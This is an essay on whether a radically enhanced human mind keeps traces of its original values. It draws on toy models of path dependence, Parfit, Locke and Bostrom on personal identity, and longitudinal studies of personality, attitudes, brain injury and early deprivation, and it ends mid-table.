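# Path dependence in human minds: does an enhanced mind keep the values of the brain it grew from?

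## What it would mean for an enhanced mind to carry its past

A process is path dependent when its end state depends on where it started or on the order of events along the way. Economists took up the term in the 1980s for cases such as the layout of the typewriter keyboard, where a few early accidents set a lasting standard. The idea also applies to a human mind that becomes far more capable than any before it. Such a mind began in one particular brain, with one childhood and a few people it loved, and its values centuries later might or might not still reflect that beginning.

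Suppose Ruth is a forty-year-old nurse in the harbour town where she grew up. She is close to her younger brother and uneasy when she is alone for long, and at nineteen she left the strict chapel she was raised in. Over several centuries she is enhanced repeatedly, until she forgets nothing and follows arguments that no living person could follow. *Human Enhancement and Personal Identity* (Brey, 2008) distinguishes enhancements that make a person merely exceptional from those that make a person superhuman. In weightlifting, a lift of 300 or 400 kilograms is exceptional, while a lift of 600 is superhuman because no human has managed it. Ruth's thinking has become superhuman in this sense. What does she now care about for its own sake, and how much of that comes from the nurse she was?

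### Two questions about Ruth

One causal question is whether the later Ruth's values contain traces of her earlier life. A trace is a feature of her later values that is there because of her history or her brain, and that would differ if these had differed. To test for one, we compare the Ruth who actually results with the Ruth who would have resulted from another childhood or another kind of brain. A value can survive without being a trace. If the later Ruth still prizes honesty, but every mind of her ability comes to prize honesty whatever its upbringing, then her upbringing does not explain it. A trace also does not have to resemble its source. If she detests religious authority, and would not have done so without the chapel, then her attitude is a trace of the chapel even though its preachers hoped for a different one.

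The other question, an evaluative one, is whether anyone should care if the traces last. The nurse might care, since the loves at stake are hers. The later Ruth may or may not care, and the people who have to live alongside her might care too.

Whether traces of Ruth's past will last and whether they matter are separate questions. Perhaps the later Ruth still puts her brother's descendants ahead of everyone else, and this matters a great deal, to them as a comfort and to the rest of the world as a bias in a very powerful being. Or perhaps she has some such leaning and it matters about as much as a regional accent. Someone could also coherently think that the traces will vanish and that this would be a serious loss. Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who expects to inherit vast estates and means to give the land to the peasants.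 He fears that his socialist ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Someone else could expect everything particular to Ruth to disappear and regret none of it, just as most adults do not regret outgrowing the fears they had at four.

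Transhumanists, who favour using technology to take people beyond present human limits, disagree on the evaluative question. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, reports Max More's view that values are the core of most people's identity, and that a radically transformed person is still the same person if the new self is consistent with the old self's values or fulfils them. Hughes holds that the self is an illusion, though perhaps a useful one. More and Hughes could accept the same forecast of what Ruth will value in the year 2500 and still disagree about whether she had lost anything.

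How much early events shape an enhanced mind's later values affects what someone in Ruth's position can do. If early values fade no matter what, her best protection is an arrangement like the Russian's, which is outside her own mind and holds even when she no longer wants it to. If early events determine much of what she later values, she has more to decide beforehand, including how old to be when the enhancement starts and which capacity to enhance first.

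### Three kinds of trace

Ruth is attached to her brother and her harbour, and an attachment is to a particular individual or place, so a kinder brother could not replace hers. People who fear losing an attachment also fear that they will no longer mind the loss. In a passage that Parfit quotes, Proust's narrator dreads a future without the friends he loves, and dreads even more that he will not grieve their absence.

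Her need for company, by contrast, is one of the drives and emotions built into a human brain, along with fear, disgust and the pleasure of eating. Nearly everyone has these, so enhanced humans might all carry the same trace, and comparing Ruth with them would not reveal it. It would show up in a comparison with a mind built differently, one that never had a body to feed or an infancy in which it depended on others.

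Attachment theory, the branch of psychology that studies close bonds, has a version of this distinction. *Stability of Attachment Style in Adolescence* (Jones, Fraley and colleagues, 2018) starts from the theory's claim that people are biologically predisposed to form close bonds, but that the quality of those bonds varies a good deal from person to person. In those terms, Ruth's need for somebody is a drive and her love for this brother is an attachment. Any habitual worry that he will leave her falls somewhere between, since it requires both an inborn need and a personal history.

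Then there are effects of the order in which a person learned things. Ruth had nursed dying patients for years before she read any moral theory. Another woman might meet the same patients and read the same books, but read the books first. By the age of five hundred the two could have identical lists of experiences and still weigh suffering differently, because whatever came first shaped how each of them understood what came next. (Careful reflection may not remove the difference, if its conclusions also depend on the order in which a mind considers the arguments.)

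Enhancement could affect these traces very differently. An engineer who understood the circuits behind a drive might weaken it directly. An order effect is spread through everything the person learned afterwards, so there is no single place to change it. Ruth could therefore take only an afternoon to lose her fear of being alone, yet keep the effects of her nursing years for good. Or she could lose her attachment to the harbour but keep her general need for a home.

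### Two toy processes

Two very simple processes show why the causal question matters. Each involves a single number, which can stand for the strength of one value.

In the fading process, each mind's distance from a common mean shrinks by 10% every decade. After *t* decades, 0.9 to the power *t* of an initial difference between two minds remains. Suppose Ruth and a stranger start ten points apart in how much weight they give to family.

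| Time elapsed | Share of the initial difference left | Gap between Ruth and the stranger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 90% | 9 points |
| 100 years | 35% | 3.5 points |
| 200 years | 12% | 1.2 points |
| 500 years | 0.5% | 0.05 points |

Over an ordinary lifetime the starting point matters a lot, but after five centuries nobody could tell from their values which of the two had been the nurse. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defines path dependence by contrasting processes that eventually lose the influence of their past states with those "unable to shake free of their history".

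The other process is a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls moves about at first and then settles, and it can settle anywhere. One run might end near 80% red and the next near 37%. Before the first draw, the expected final share is 1/2. If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the expected final share rises to 2/3, because the expected share after any draw equals the share before it. For example, the next draw makes the share 3/4 with probability 2/3 or 1/2 with probability 1/3, which averages to 2/3. A blue first draw lowers the expected final share to 1/3. The first draw moves the share by about 17 percentage points, whereas the hundredth moves it by less than one.

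Each draw represents an occasion when Ruth acts on one value or another. She visits her brother, the visit deepens the tie, and the deeper tie makes the next visit more likely. The dispute over the causal question is about whether values develop like the fading process or like the urn. In the first case, learning and reflection lead all sufficiently capable minds to the same values, and Ruth's childhood only delays when she reaches them. If values develop like the urn, learning builds on the values she already has, and a longer life mostly reinforces the ones she acted on early.

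As Page (2006) points out in *Path Dependence*, the urn's future depends on how many times each colour has come up and not on the order, which limits it as a model of the third kind of trace. Three reds followed by a blue leave four red balls and two blue, and so does a blue followed by three reds. Each sequence has the same probability, 1 in 20. Page reserves "path dependence" for processes in which order can matter, and coins the joke term "phat dependence" for cases like the urn. The urn is path dependent on David's broader definition, because its long-run distribution is a function of its own history. It is therefore a fair model of an attachment that grows with use, but a poor model of the difference between nursing first and reading first. Order would matter if the first ball drawn went back with five more of its colour, and every later ball with one more. Drawing red then blue would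 then leave six red and two blue, while drawing blue then red would leave two red and six blue.

Page also distinguishes between history affecting what happens next and history affecting where the process ends up. The first does not imply the second. If each drawn ball goes back into the urn with another of the opposite colour, every draw still depends on earlier draws, but the share of red always returns to one half. So even if we found the harbour town's influence on Ruth's values after two hundred years, it might be gone after two thousand.

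By the Ergodic Theorem, a system has a single long-run pattern, whatever its starting point, if it has a finite number of possible states, fixed rules for moving among them, and some route from every state to every other. History can matter in the long run only if at least one of these conditions fails. Radical enhancement seems likely to break some of them, because it changes the rules by which a mind changes and adds states that no human mind could occupy. That makes lasting traces of the past possible but does not guarantee them. Page constructs an urn in which both colours reinforce themselves, but one always wins because its reinforcement is much stronger. Some values might have a similar advantage in any very capable mind.

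Observations over a short period may not be enough to distinguish the two patterns. In *Patterns of Continuity*, Fraley and Roberts (2005) drew two curves through a set of correlations between adults' personality scores on two occasions. Both curves fitted, although one fell to zero as the interval lengthened and the other levelled off at about 0.55. Distinguishing them requires comparing correlations over many intervals. Jones and colleagues did this with teenagers, using five yearly assessments between the ages of about fourteen and eighteen. A model in which early differences in attachment style level off above zero fitted better than one in which they fade.

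The study measured attachment styles over four years of adolescence, so it offers only limited evidence about whether values would last five centuries. It does suggest a possibility that neither toy process includes. Jones and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to a stable factor underneath each person's changing scores, which doesn't require urn-like reinforcement. This is a fading process in which each person returns to their own mean. Built-in drives could work the same way across a whole species, in which case they would last until enhancement changed the underlying factor.

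### Whether Ruth lasts, and whether her values do

People often say that someone is not the same person after an accident or a conversion. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) separates two meanings of "same" that this remark mixes. A white billiard ball painted red has changed in quality, but it is still one and the same ball, so it keeps its numerical identity. Likewise, a man whose character has changed can be numerically the same man, though on some views a large enough change in quality would end him and leave someone else in his place.

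Narrative identity is a separate matter, and DeGrazia's *Human Identity and Bioethics* uses the term for the characteristics that are especially salient in a person's conception of herself. Brey considers a person's understanding of how she became who she is an important part of that conception. People usually attribute their traits to birth or to upbringing and effort, and enhancement adds the explanation that somebody engineered them. These explanations can be wrong. The later Ruth may believe that she reasoned her way to her distrust of authority, and leave out the chapel. She may also describe herself as a harbour girl long after the harbour has stopped meaning anything to her.

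The most influential account of what makes someone numerically the same person over time goes back to Locke in the seventeenth century. *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* defines a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. A person's identity reaches as far back as their consciousness, which readers have generally taken to mean as far back as their memory. For Locke, a change in the substance that thinks no more makes two persons than a change of clothes makes two men. On this view, if Ruth remembers the ward, she is the person who worked there, whatever now runs her mind.

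Taken literally, the view is too strict, since it would be impossible for anyone to forget anything they had done. Parfit notes that he cannot remember putting on his shirt that morning. His repair has two parts. He admits more links than memory alone, including the link between an intention and the act that carries it out, and the persistence of a belief or desire. He then distinguishes two relations that these links can form:

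- Psychological connectedness is the holding of particular direct links between a person at one time and a person at another. It comes in degrees. Parfit calls it strong when the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people.
- Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Ruth today has strong links to Ruth yesterday, who had them to Ruth the day before, and so on back, even if very few links run directly from one end of the chain to the other.

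Only continuity can serve as a criterion of numerical identity. If A is B and B is C, then A is C, but A can be strongly connected to B, and B to C, without A being strongly connected to C. Parfit also requires that no one else be continuous with the same past, and that the continuity have the right kind of cause. On the strictest version of the causal requirement, only normal causes count, so a character remains continuous if it changes through age or experience, but not if direct tampering with the brain changes it radically and against the person's wishes. Looser versions accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all. Some enhancements would meet only the looser versions.

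None of this requires accepting Parfit's more controversial claim that identity is not what matters in survival. The definitions are useful for Ruth's case because enhancement could weaken some links while preserving others, whereas ordinary ageing tends to weaken them together. A normal woman of ninety has lost many of her memories of being twenty and many of the desires she had then. The later Ruth, who forgets nothing from the start of her enhancement on, could recall every hour of her last visit to her brother and have no particular wish to see him. Her memories would connect her to the nurse she had been more closely than most people are connected to themselves a month ago, even if she shared almost none of the nurse's concerns.

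## A child who grows into an adult

Growing up is the one large increase in mental capacity that everybody has seen. At two, Ruth could not follow an argument or make a plan for next week. By twenty-five she was a nurse who could work out a drug dose in her head and think about her own death. She had also lost a few abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent. She cared about almost entirely different things, yet hardly anyone would call growing into this adult a misfortune for the two-year-old.

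Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, uses the case of a child growing into an adult to defend enhancement. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity, for staying healthy, thinking or feeling, far above anything a current human could reach without new technology. Some people object that a person who began such a change would not survive it, and so could not benefit from it. Bostrom replies by applying the objectors' test of identity to a child.

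Someone who objects that enhancement destroys identity may mean numerical identity, narrative identity or sameness of character. For any of these, she can set a low or high standard for what counts as keeping one's identity. If the standard is low, a child keeps her identity as she grows up, and an adult keeps hers through any change no more profound than that, including some changes that would make her posthuman. If the standard is high, becoming posthuman destroys identity, but so does growing up, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for the child. Anyone who rejects enhancement on grounds of identity therefore has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to growing up.

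Bostrom uses this point against Walter Glannon, a bioethicist who had argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable. Glannon held that a person has a stake only in later stages of her life that are psychologically connected to the present, and he thought such connections could not last two centuries. Bostrom doubts this, since people can already conceive of projects that would take hundreds of years, and a better memory would solve the problem of forgetting. He adds that adults do not remember what it was like to be a small child, and small children make no plans for decades ahead. Glannon's test would therefore imply that it is undesirable for a small child to grow up.

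The argument has a gap, because someone could choose a standard that growing up meets but a larger change does not. A person who only stops ageing has probably changed less than a toddler who becomes an adult, so Bostrom's comparison covers her. By the age of five hundred, Ruth may have changed much more than the toddler did, and the argument includes no way to compare the sizes of the two changes.

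It also leaves the causal question open. If the standard is high, Bostrom accepts that the earlier self is gone but denies that this is bad. His argument would be unaffected if Ruth lost every trace of the nurse.

### How Ruth differs from a child

A two-year-old has few settled values to lose. She loves her parents, but she has made no promises and joined no causes. Bostrom grants that commitments matter. He imagines a Mr Bloggs who is devoted to his wife, whose deepest wishes include that he not become posthuman. The change might be bad for him overall, even if it made him healthier and wiser. Bostrom thinks such cases are rare, because a posthuman could keep most human commitments and could often keep them better. Even so, the forty-year-old Ruth has commitments of this kind that a toddler lacks.

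Bostrom could answer by choosing an older child. At twelve, Ruth believed what the chapel taught her and would have been appalled to learn that she would leave it. She lost values she already held, yet few people outside the chapel would say that growing up had harmed her. Bostrom also writes that we should not hold technological change to a stricter standard than changes in adult life such as migration, a new career or a religious conversion. But conversion changes settled values while leaving intelligence roughly the same, and a child's capacity grows enormously before most of her values have settled. Ruth's enhancement differs from both because it hugely increases her capacity after her values have settled.

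Another problem is that everyone who approves of growing up has already done it, and judges it by the values it gave them. The chapel's elders, who have different values, would call Ruth's development a loss. Bostrom might say that an adult is the better judge because she has been both a child and an adult. But he cannot rely on this much, because he told Glannon that adults do not remember early childhood.

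*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason to be careful with the common verdict. People who improve themselves may think they are uncovering someone they were always capable of being, rather than changing. If we see growing up this way, we would be slow to notice anything we lost in the process. A posthuman could describe her own past in the same way, whatever values she had ended up with.

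A second difference is that children grow up according to an evolved programme. One objection based on this difference is that growing up is good for a child because it is natural for her. Bostrom replies that if people ordinarily became posthuman, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune, just as we now do when a child fails to develop adult abilities. This seems right, but it doesn't address a second objection, which is about reliability. Human development has run billions of times, and natural selection has weeded out many variants that left adults unable to live together or raise children. Nothing has tested enhancements in that way. Bostrom would probably classify this as an objection about risk, which his paper deliberately sets aside to ask whether becoming posthuman *could* be good for someone. But the difference is serious for anyone trying to predict Ruth's values.

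Adults also guide a child. They already have the abilities she is acquiring, know roughly where she is heading, and correct her when she goes wrong. The first person to be radically enhanced would have no such guide. Bostrom could reply that the second person would have one, and that an adult can choose each step of an enhancement, whereas a child doesn't choose puberty. Choice is an advantage, but it would help Ruth less than guidance would, because she would be choosing each step without knowing anyone who had taken it.

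### Measuring what lasts

Studies that follow people from their teens into old age bear directly on the causal question. Psychologists distinguish stability in a group's average score from rank-order stability, which is how well people keep their order within the group. In an example from W. W. Norton's *Personality Development*, a textbook chapter, three children score 20, 40 and 60 for agreeableness, and as young adults they score 40, 60 and 80. The average has risen by 20 points, but the order is the same, and the correlation between the early and later scores is a perfect 1.0.

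Rank-order stability is the more useful of the two for finding traces. If the kindest teenagers become the kindest pensioners, something that distinguished them at the start has lasted, whether it was in their genes, their upbringing or the surroundings they kept returning to. An equal increase in everyone's kindness with age would be evidence about human ageing, but not about any one childhood.

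Minds can become almost identical even when rank-order stability is high. Suppose the three children had grown up to score 49, 50 and 51. The correlation would again be 1.0, although the gap between the highest and lowest scores would have shrunk from 40 points to 2. The gap between Ruth and the stranger shrinks in the same way during the fading process.

Measurement error has the opposite effect and makes people look less stable than they are. Someone who fills in a questionnaire on a bad day gets a score that is partly error, and the error at 16 is unrelated to the error at 66. In the usual formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the true correlation is .50 and both tests have a reliability of .70, researchers will observe a correlation of .35.

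### From adolescence to old age

*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared how 1,795 Americans described their own personalities in high school in 1960 and again 50 years later. The questionnaire covered ten traits, including calmness, sociability and tidiness. The average rank-order correlation between the two reports was .23, and individual traits ranged from .09 for impulsiveness to .34 for an interest in culture and refinement. Correcting for measurement error raised the average to .31, but this correction is uncertain because the reliabilities came from only 38 people who took the test twice, two weeks apart. Over those 50 years, the average person changed by half a standard deviation, mostly towards greater maturity.

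The raw figure of .23 is close to what Fraley and Roberts predicted in 2005. They estimated that correlations starting in adolescence would fall with time and then level off at about .20, but they had no data on intervals longer than 30 years. The result therefore favours a lasting component in each person over a complete fade, at least within one lifetime.

Damian and colleagues also looked at each person's profile, meaning which of the ten traits were high and which were low. The average correlation between a person's profile at 16 and at 66 was .37. Much of this similarity, perhaps about half, came from features that most people share. When the researchers subtracted the sample's average scores, the correlation fell to .17. People's profiles also became more typical over those years, as their average correlation with the sample's average profile rose from .51 to .62.

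A Scottish study found even less continuity. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) followed up members of a sample of 1,208 people born in 1936, whose teachers had rated them at about 14 on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness. At 77, 174 of them rated themselves on the same characteristics and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. The correlations over 63 years ranged from −.14 to .12, and none showed statistically significant stability. The researchers also derived a single factor, dependability, from all six ratings, and the correlation between the teachers' ratings and the participants' own on this factor was −.04.

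Damian and colleagues doubt that these figures show a real absence of stability, because the study used six single questions and different raters at the two ages. The Scottish data support the second objection. When the 77-year-olds rated themselves and a friend or relative rated them at the same time, the two ratings correlated at only .26 to .48, so a teacher's rating from 1950 was unlikely to do better. Harris and colleagues respond that a study in Hawaii also started from teachers' ratings and found correlations of .25 for conscientiousness and .29 for extraversion 40 years later. Their own more complex model, designed to remove the raters' biases, gave .26 for stability of moods and .22 for conscientiousness, although only the first was statistically significant. With so few people, the margins of error are wide enough that the two studies may not disagree. Personality at 14 or 16 seems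 to predict personality in old age weakly, and perhaps very weakly.

The same Scots were far more consistent in intelligence. Deary and Brett (2015), in *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age*, found a correlation of .72 between an intelligence test given individually at age 11 and a word-reading test that 131 of them took at 77. The table converts these correlations into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher early score also has the higher later score, assuming scores are normally distributed. A 50% chance would mean that the early score was no help in predicting which person scored higher later.

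| Study | Measure | Ages | Correlation | Chance that the order stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harris and colleagues | Dependability, teacher's rating then self-rating | 14 and 77 | −.04 | 49% |
| Damian and colleagues | Ten traits, self-rated | 16 and 67 | .23 | 57% |
| Damian and colleagues | The same, corrected for error | 16 and 67 | .31 | 60% |
| Deary and Brett | Intelligence and word-reading tests | 11 and 77 | .72 | 76% |

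Measured stability depends heavily on the age at which the measurements begin. Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), in *Personality Stability and Change*, combined longitudinal studies published since 2005, with 178,503 participants in the analysis of rank order. Stability rose steeply through early life and levelled off in young adulthood, with little sign of increase after 25. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, followed 1,110 adults of Mexican origin for 12 years, from a median age of about 38, and found correlations of .66 to .80. The plateau may not last, since *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, an analysis of large Australian and German panels, found that stability declined after about 50, clearly in Australia and less clearly in Germany.

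For Ruth, these results suggest that the age at which enhancement begins could matter a lot. An enhancement at 14 would act on a personality that was going to change substantially anyway, while one at 40 would act on a personality that had already settled about as much as human personalities do.

Most people expect more permanence than the data show. Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents put personality traits below nearly everything else on the list. The researchers then analysed eight panels from four countries, with 166,971 participants, and found that average levels of the same traits change as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem do, and often more. Anyone who feels sure that the five-hundred-year-old Ruth would be recognisably herself may be relying on the same mistaken intuition.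 (These are changes in averages, however, which rank-order stability can survive.)

### Attitudes and values

Personality traits are patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour. They are related to values, but a tidy, sociable person may care about almost anything. Surveys that repeat the same questions about politics, religion and family measure people's values more directly.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, describe two models of how a person answers the same survey question over the years. Under "active updating", each answer is the previous answer plus the effect of events since then, so a change lasts until something else disturbs it. Under "settled dispositions", each answer is a fixed personal baseline plus a temporary influence, so any change tends to reverse.

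Three interviews are enough to tell the models apart. Suppose someone is asked to rate her support for a policy from 1 to 7, and answers 2 the first time and 6 the second. If she has updated, the best prediction for her third answer is 6. If her disposition is settled, 2 and 6 are both noisy readings of the same baseline, and the best prediction is their average, 4. Kiley and Vaisey estimated where real answers fall between these extremes with the equation

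*predicted third answer* = α + β[φ × *second answer* + (1 − φ) × *first answer*]

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The weight φ is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using panels that answered three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. About 40% of the questions showed no updating, and most of the rest showed only a little. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults, on high-profile issues such as gay rights, and in public behaviour such as going to church. A follow-up paper, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), analysed each question in each panel separately with a different statistical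 method. A model of settled dispositions fitted the answers better in 71% of the 536 cases, a model of active updating fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home.

Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in teenagers' attachment styles, with each person varying around their own mean. This pattern would also explain how public opinion can shift when few individuals change their views. In a 1972 survey, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the researchers stopped asking. If such changes happen mostly because younger generations replace older ones, as Kiley and Vaisey believe, people who live for centuries might still hold attitudes that everyone born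 later finds repugnant.

Four years is a short time, though, and small rates of change add up. Suppose that each year 1% of people change their minds for good about some question. After four years about 4% will have done so, and a survey could easily miss a change that small, as Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge in general terms. After 50 years the share is about 40%, and after 500 years more than 99%. Measurement error also makes people look more settled than they are, because a careless answer that disappears at the next interview looks like a temporary change of mind.

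Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objects that the case for settled dispositions rests on short panels, while a growing number of studies with longer panels find that attitudes change after major life transitions. Lersch's own model, applied to six long-running panels, allows for both early imprinting and later change. The strength of each matters a great deal for someone who expects to live through many more transitions than usual.

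Financial risk-taking is a clearer example of the lasting effects of experience. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) studied American households surveyed between 1960 and 2007. For each household, they calculated a weighted average of the stock-market returns over its members' lives. People who had experienced low returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares, and those who owned shares put less of their money into them. The researchers controlled for age, calendar year and household characteristics, so the pattern is not simply due to older people being more cautious. In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011), Nagel contrasts living through the Great Depression with reading about it, and describes significant effects of experience "even decades after the fact".

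Part of this effect concerns beliefs, since people with bad experiences were also more pessimistic about future returns. The enhanced Ruth could study every market in history and quickly correct a mistaken forecast. But a dislike of risk is closer to a value, and more data would not show it to be an error.

The weighted average also suggests how such a trace might eventually disappear. If every year counted equally, a ten-year slump would make up a third of a thirty-year-old's experience but only 2% of a five-hundred-year-old's. Recent years actually counted for more, particularly among younger people, so an early slump would fade even faster. This is much more like the fading process than the urn, though the fading is slow compared with a human life.

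### Whether intelligence pushes values one way

None of these findings shows what greater intelligence does to values. If it pushes everyone's values in the same direction, a large enough increase might overwhelm the differences people start with. Deary, Batty and Gale came closest to testing this in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008). Their sample was 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970, who took intelligence tests at age 10 and answered questions about social attitudes at 30. Children with higher scores tended to be more opposed to racism, more supportive of working mothers, more socially liberal and more trusting of democratic politics as adults.

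The British data fit two readings. One is that intelligence helps people see through prejudice, and a much more intelligent mind would go further in the same direction. But brighter children also stay longer in education, which accounted for part of the association, and they may differ from others in family background. They also all grew up in one country while its educated classes were becoming more liberal. The other reading is that clever children are quick to learn whatever the educated people around them believe. In that case, the brightest children of another century would have moved towards different values, and more intelligence would strengthen the influence of time and place. Separating the two readings would require comparing societies whose educated classes disagree.

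Studies of personality give little support to the idea that higher intelligence has a general effect on how personality develops. Atherton and colleagues found that how adults' traits developed over 12 years had few associations with IQ or education. In the Scottish sample, people who knew the participants at 77 rated those with higher childhood IQ as more dependable, with correlations of .23 and .18 for two childhood tests. The participants' ratings of their own dependability were barely related to childhood IQ, with correlations of .04 and .08. Harris and colleagues found that childhood IQ no longer predicted dependability once they accounted for later intelligence, and they suspect that observers partly mistake cleverness for good character.

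This evidence is also hard to apply to Ruth because the British study compared people who differed in intelligence from the start, and did not make anyone more intelligent. A bright child uses her intelligence as she forms her values. Ruth would gain her added intelligence after her values had formed, and might use it mainly to pursue or defend them.

All of these people also stayed within the human range, and the most intelligent of them differed from the average far less than the enhanced Ruth would. A tendency that holds between an IQ of 80 and one of 140 could continue, level off or reverse above that. The range was even narrower among the Scots who took part at 77, whose childhood IQs had only 53% of the variance in the original sample. The studies of personality began at 14 or 16, after most of the growth in capacity that Bostrom's argument relies on. Nobody has measured a mind's settled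 values and then watched its abilities grow nearly as much as they do between infancy and adulthood.

Correlations reflect only differences between people, so these studies also could not detect traces of the drives that everyone shares. Finding those traces requires studying people whose early care or brain differed sharply from the usual, as happens after severe deprivation or injury.

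## Brains injured or altered at different ages

Suppose two people suffer the same brain injury and receive the same careful upbringing, but one is injured in infancy and the other at thirty. The injury and the upbringing came in opposite orders, so if the two people end up different, their minds are path dependent in Page's strict sense. Running this experiment would be unethical, but accidents and tumours have produced a few cases close to it.

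Most of these cases involve the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. Neurologists think its lower middle region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, helps people make decisions by attaching emotions to the likely results of a choice.

### Damage in infancy and damage in adulthood

In 1999, neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. One was a 20-year-old woman. A vehicle had run over her when she was 15 months old, and she seemed to recover within days. At three, she hardly responded to punishment. By 14, her behaviour was so disruptive that she had to enter the first of several treatment facilities. She stole, lied constantly and had no friends, and when she had a baby she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The other was a 23-year-old man who had a brain tumour removed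 at three months. His problems developed more slowly, but as an adult he lied, stole, ran up large debts and sometimes assaulted people. Neither showed guilt. Both had grown up in stable homes with college-educated parents, and their siblings had turned out well.

Both patients scored normally on tests of memory, language, arithmetic and verbal reasoning. On moral dilemmas, however, they reasoned much as a ten-year-old does, mostly about how to avoid punishment. They also missed the main point of social conflicts and could think of few ways to resolve them. People who suffer similar damage as adults do much better on such tests. They can explain the rules and solve the social problems, although they make bad decisions in their own lives. The Iowa team had studied more than 25 such patients. Few of them stole or attacked anyone, and any harm their decisions caused was usually to themselves.

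Patients with early damage and patients with adult damage performed alike on a gambling task in which some decks of cards pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Healthy players learn to avoid these decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before making a risky choice. Both groups of patients kept choosing the bad decks and did not develop the warning sweat. So both lacked this emotional signal, but only the patients with early damage also lacked the knowledge that the signal normally helps a child acquire.

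The likely explanation is that the adult patients had decades of social learning from before the damage, when the region still worked, and could draw on it afterwards. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) offers a similar explanation in its report on a 14-year-old boy born with a malformation in this region.

This suggests that a lesson learned through an emotion can outlast the emotion. If an engineer removed guilt from Ruth's brain when she was forty, she would still know what guilt had taught her, but she might never have learned it if the engineer had removed guilt in her first year. But the adult patients often failed to act on the rules they knew, so what survived may have been closer to a belief than to a value.

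There were only two patients, and their injuries differed. The woman had damage on both sides of the brain, and the man only on the right. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues therefore ran a larger comparison in 2014. *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer* (Ulu, 2014) reports that it included eight people whose ventromedial region was damaged by the age of 16, nine with early damage elsewhere in the brain, six whose ventromedial region was damaged in adulthood, and twelve healthy people. Each participant judged 50 imaginary actions.

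Some of these actions were self-serving, such as lying on a résumé or harming an annoying boss. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) reports that patients with early damage approved of them significantly more often than any other group. Patients injured before the age of five approved most often, followed by those injured during their school years. Patients injured as adults rejected such actions about as firmly as healthy people did. When a minor wrong would keep someone else safe, such as a lie to protect others from physical harm, the patients with early damage answered like everyone else. They seemed to recognise other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own.

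This gradient is better evidence about timing than the two original cases, because the comparison group with early damage elsewhere in the brain makes it unlikely that just any childhood brain injury would have the same effect. But splitting eight patients by age leaves only a handful in each group, and the results for the adult patients and the healthy people came from an earlier study. The answers were also about imaginary actions, and the adult patients studied in Iowa show how far a person's answers can differ from her conduct. Doctors are also more likely to notice and write up a child with a frontal injury if the child later gets into trouble, so researchers may never hear of those who grow up without difficulty.

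In *Late recovery from acquired sociopathy in a boy*, de Oliveira-Souza, Moll and colleagues (2024) describe a gentle, introverted adolescent who became severely antisocial after an injury to the front left of his brain. Nine years later, his antisocial behaviour began to fade and he took more responsibility for his family, though he was more outgoing and assertive than he had been before the injury. They attribute the recovery partly to his youth and partly to his intact ventromedial cortex. His change would have been classed as permanent in a study that ended after five years, which is a reason for caution about every effect reported as permanent in this literature.

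### Early deprivation

In the last years of Nicolae Ceaușescu's rule, Romania kept many young children in institutions with too little food, poor hygiene and almost no personal care. After the regime fell, British families adopted some of them. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) followed 165 of these adoptees and 52 children adopted within the UK who had not suffered such deprivation, assessing both groups at 6, 11 and 15, and again between 22 and 25.

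The Romanian children had usually entered an institution soon after birth. When they left depended largely on when the regime fell, and much less on what they were like. Those who had spent under six months in an institution, or had come straight from their own families, did about as well as the UK adoptees on most measures. The lasting problems were among the 98 who had spent more than six months in one, 72 of whom provided data as young adults.

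The table compares this group with the UK adoptees. Each figure is a difference in log odds, so zero means a problem was equally common in both groups, and a positive figure means it was more common among the deprived children. "Disinhibited social engagement" means being too friendly with strangers, intrusive, and unaware of social boundaries.

| Problem | Age 6 | Age 11 | Age 15 | Ages 22–25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
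| IQ below 80 | 4.4 | 5.4 | no estimate | 0.6 |
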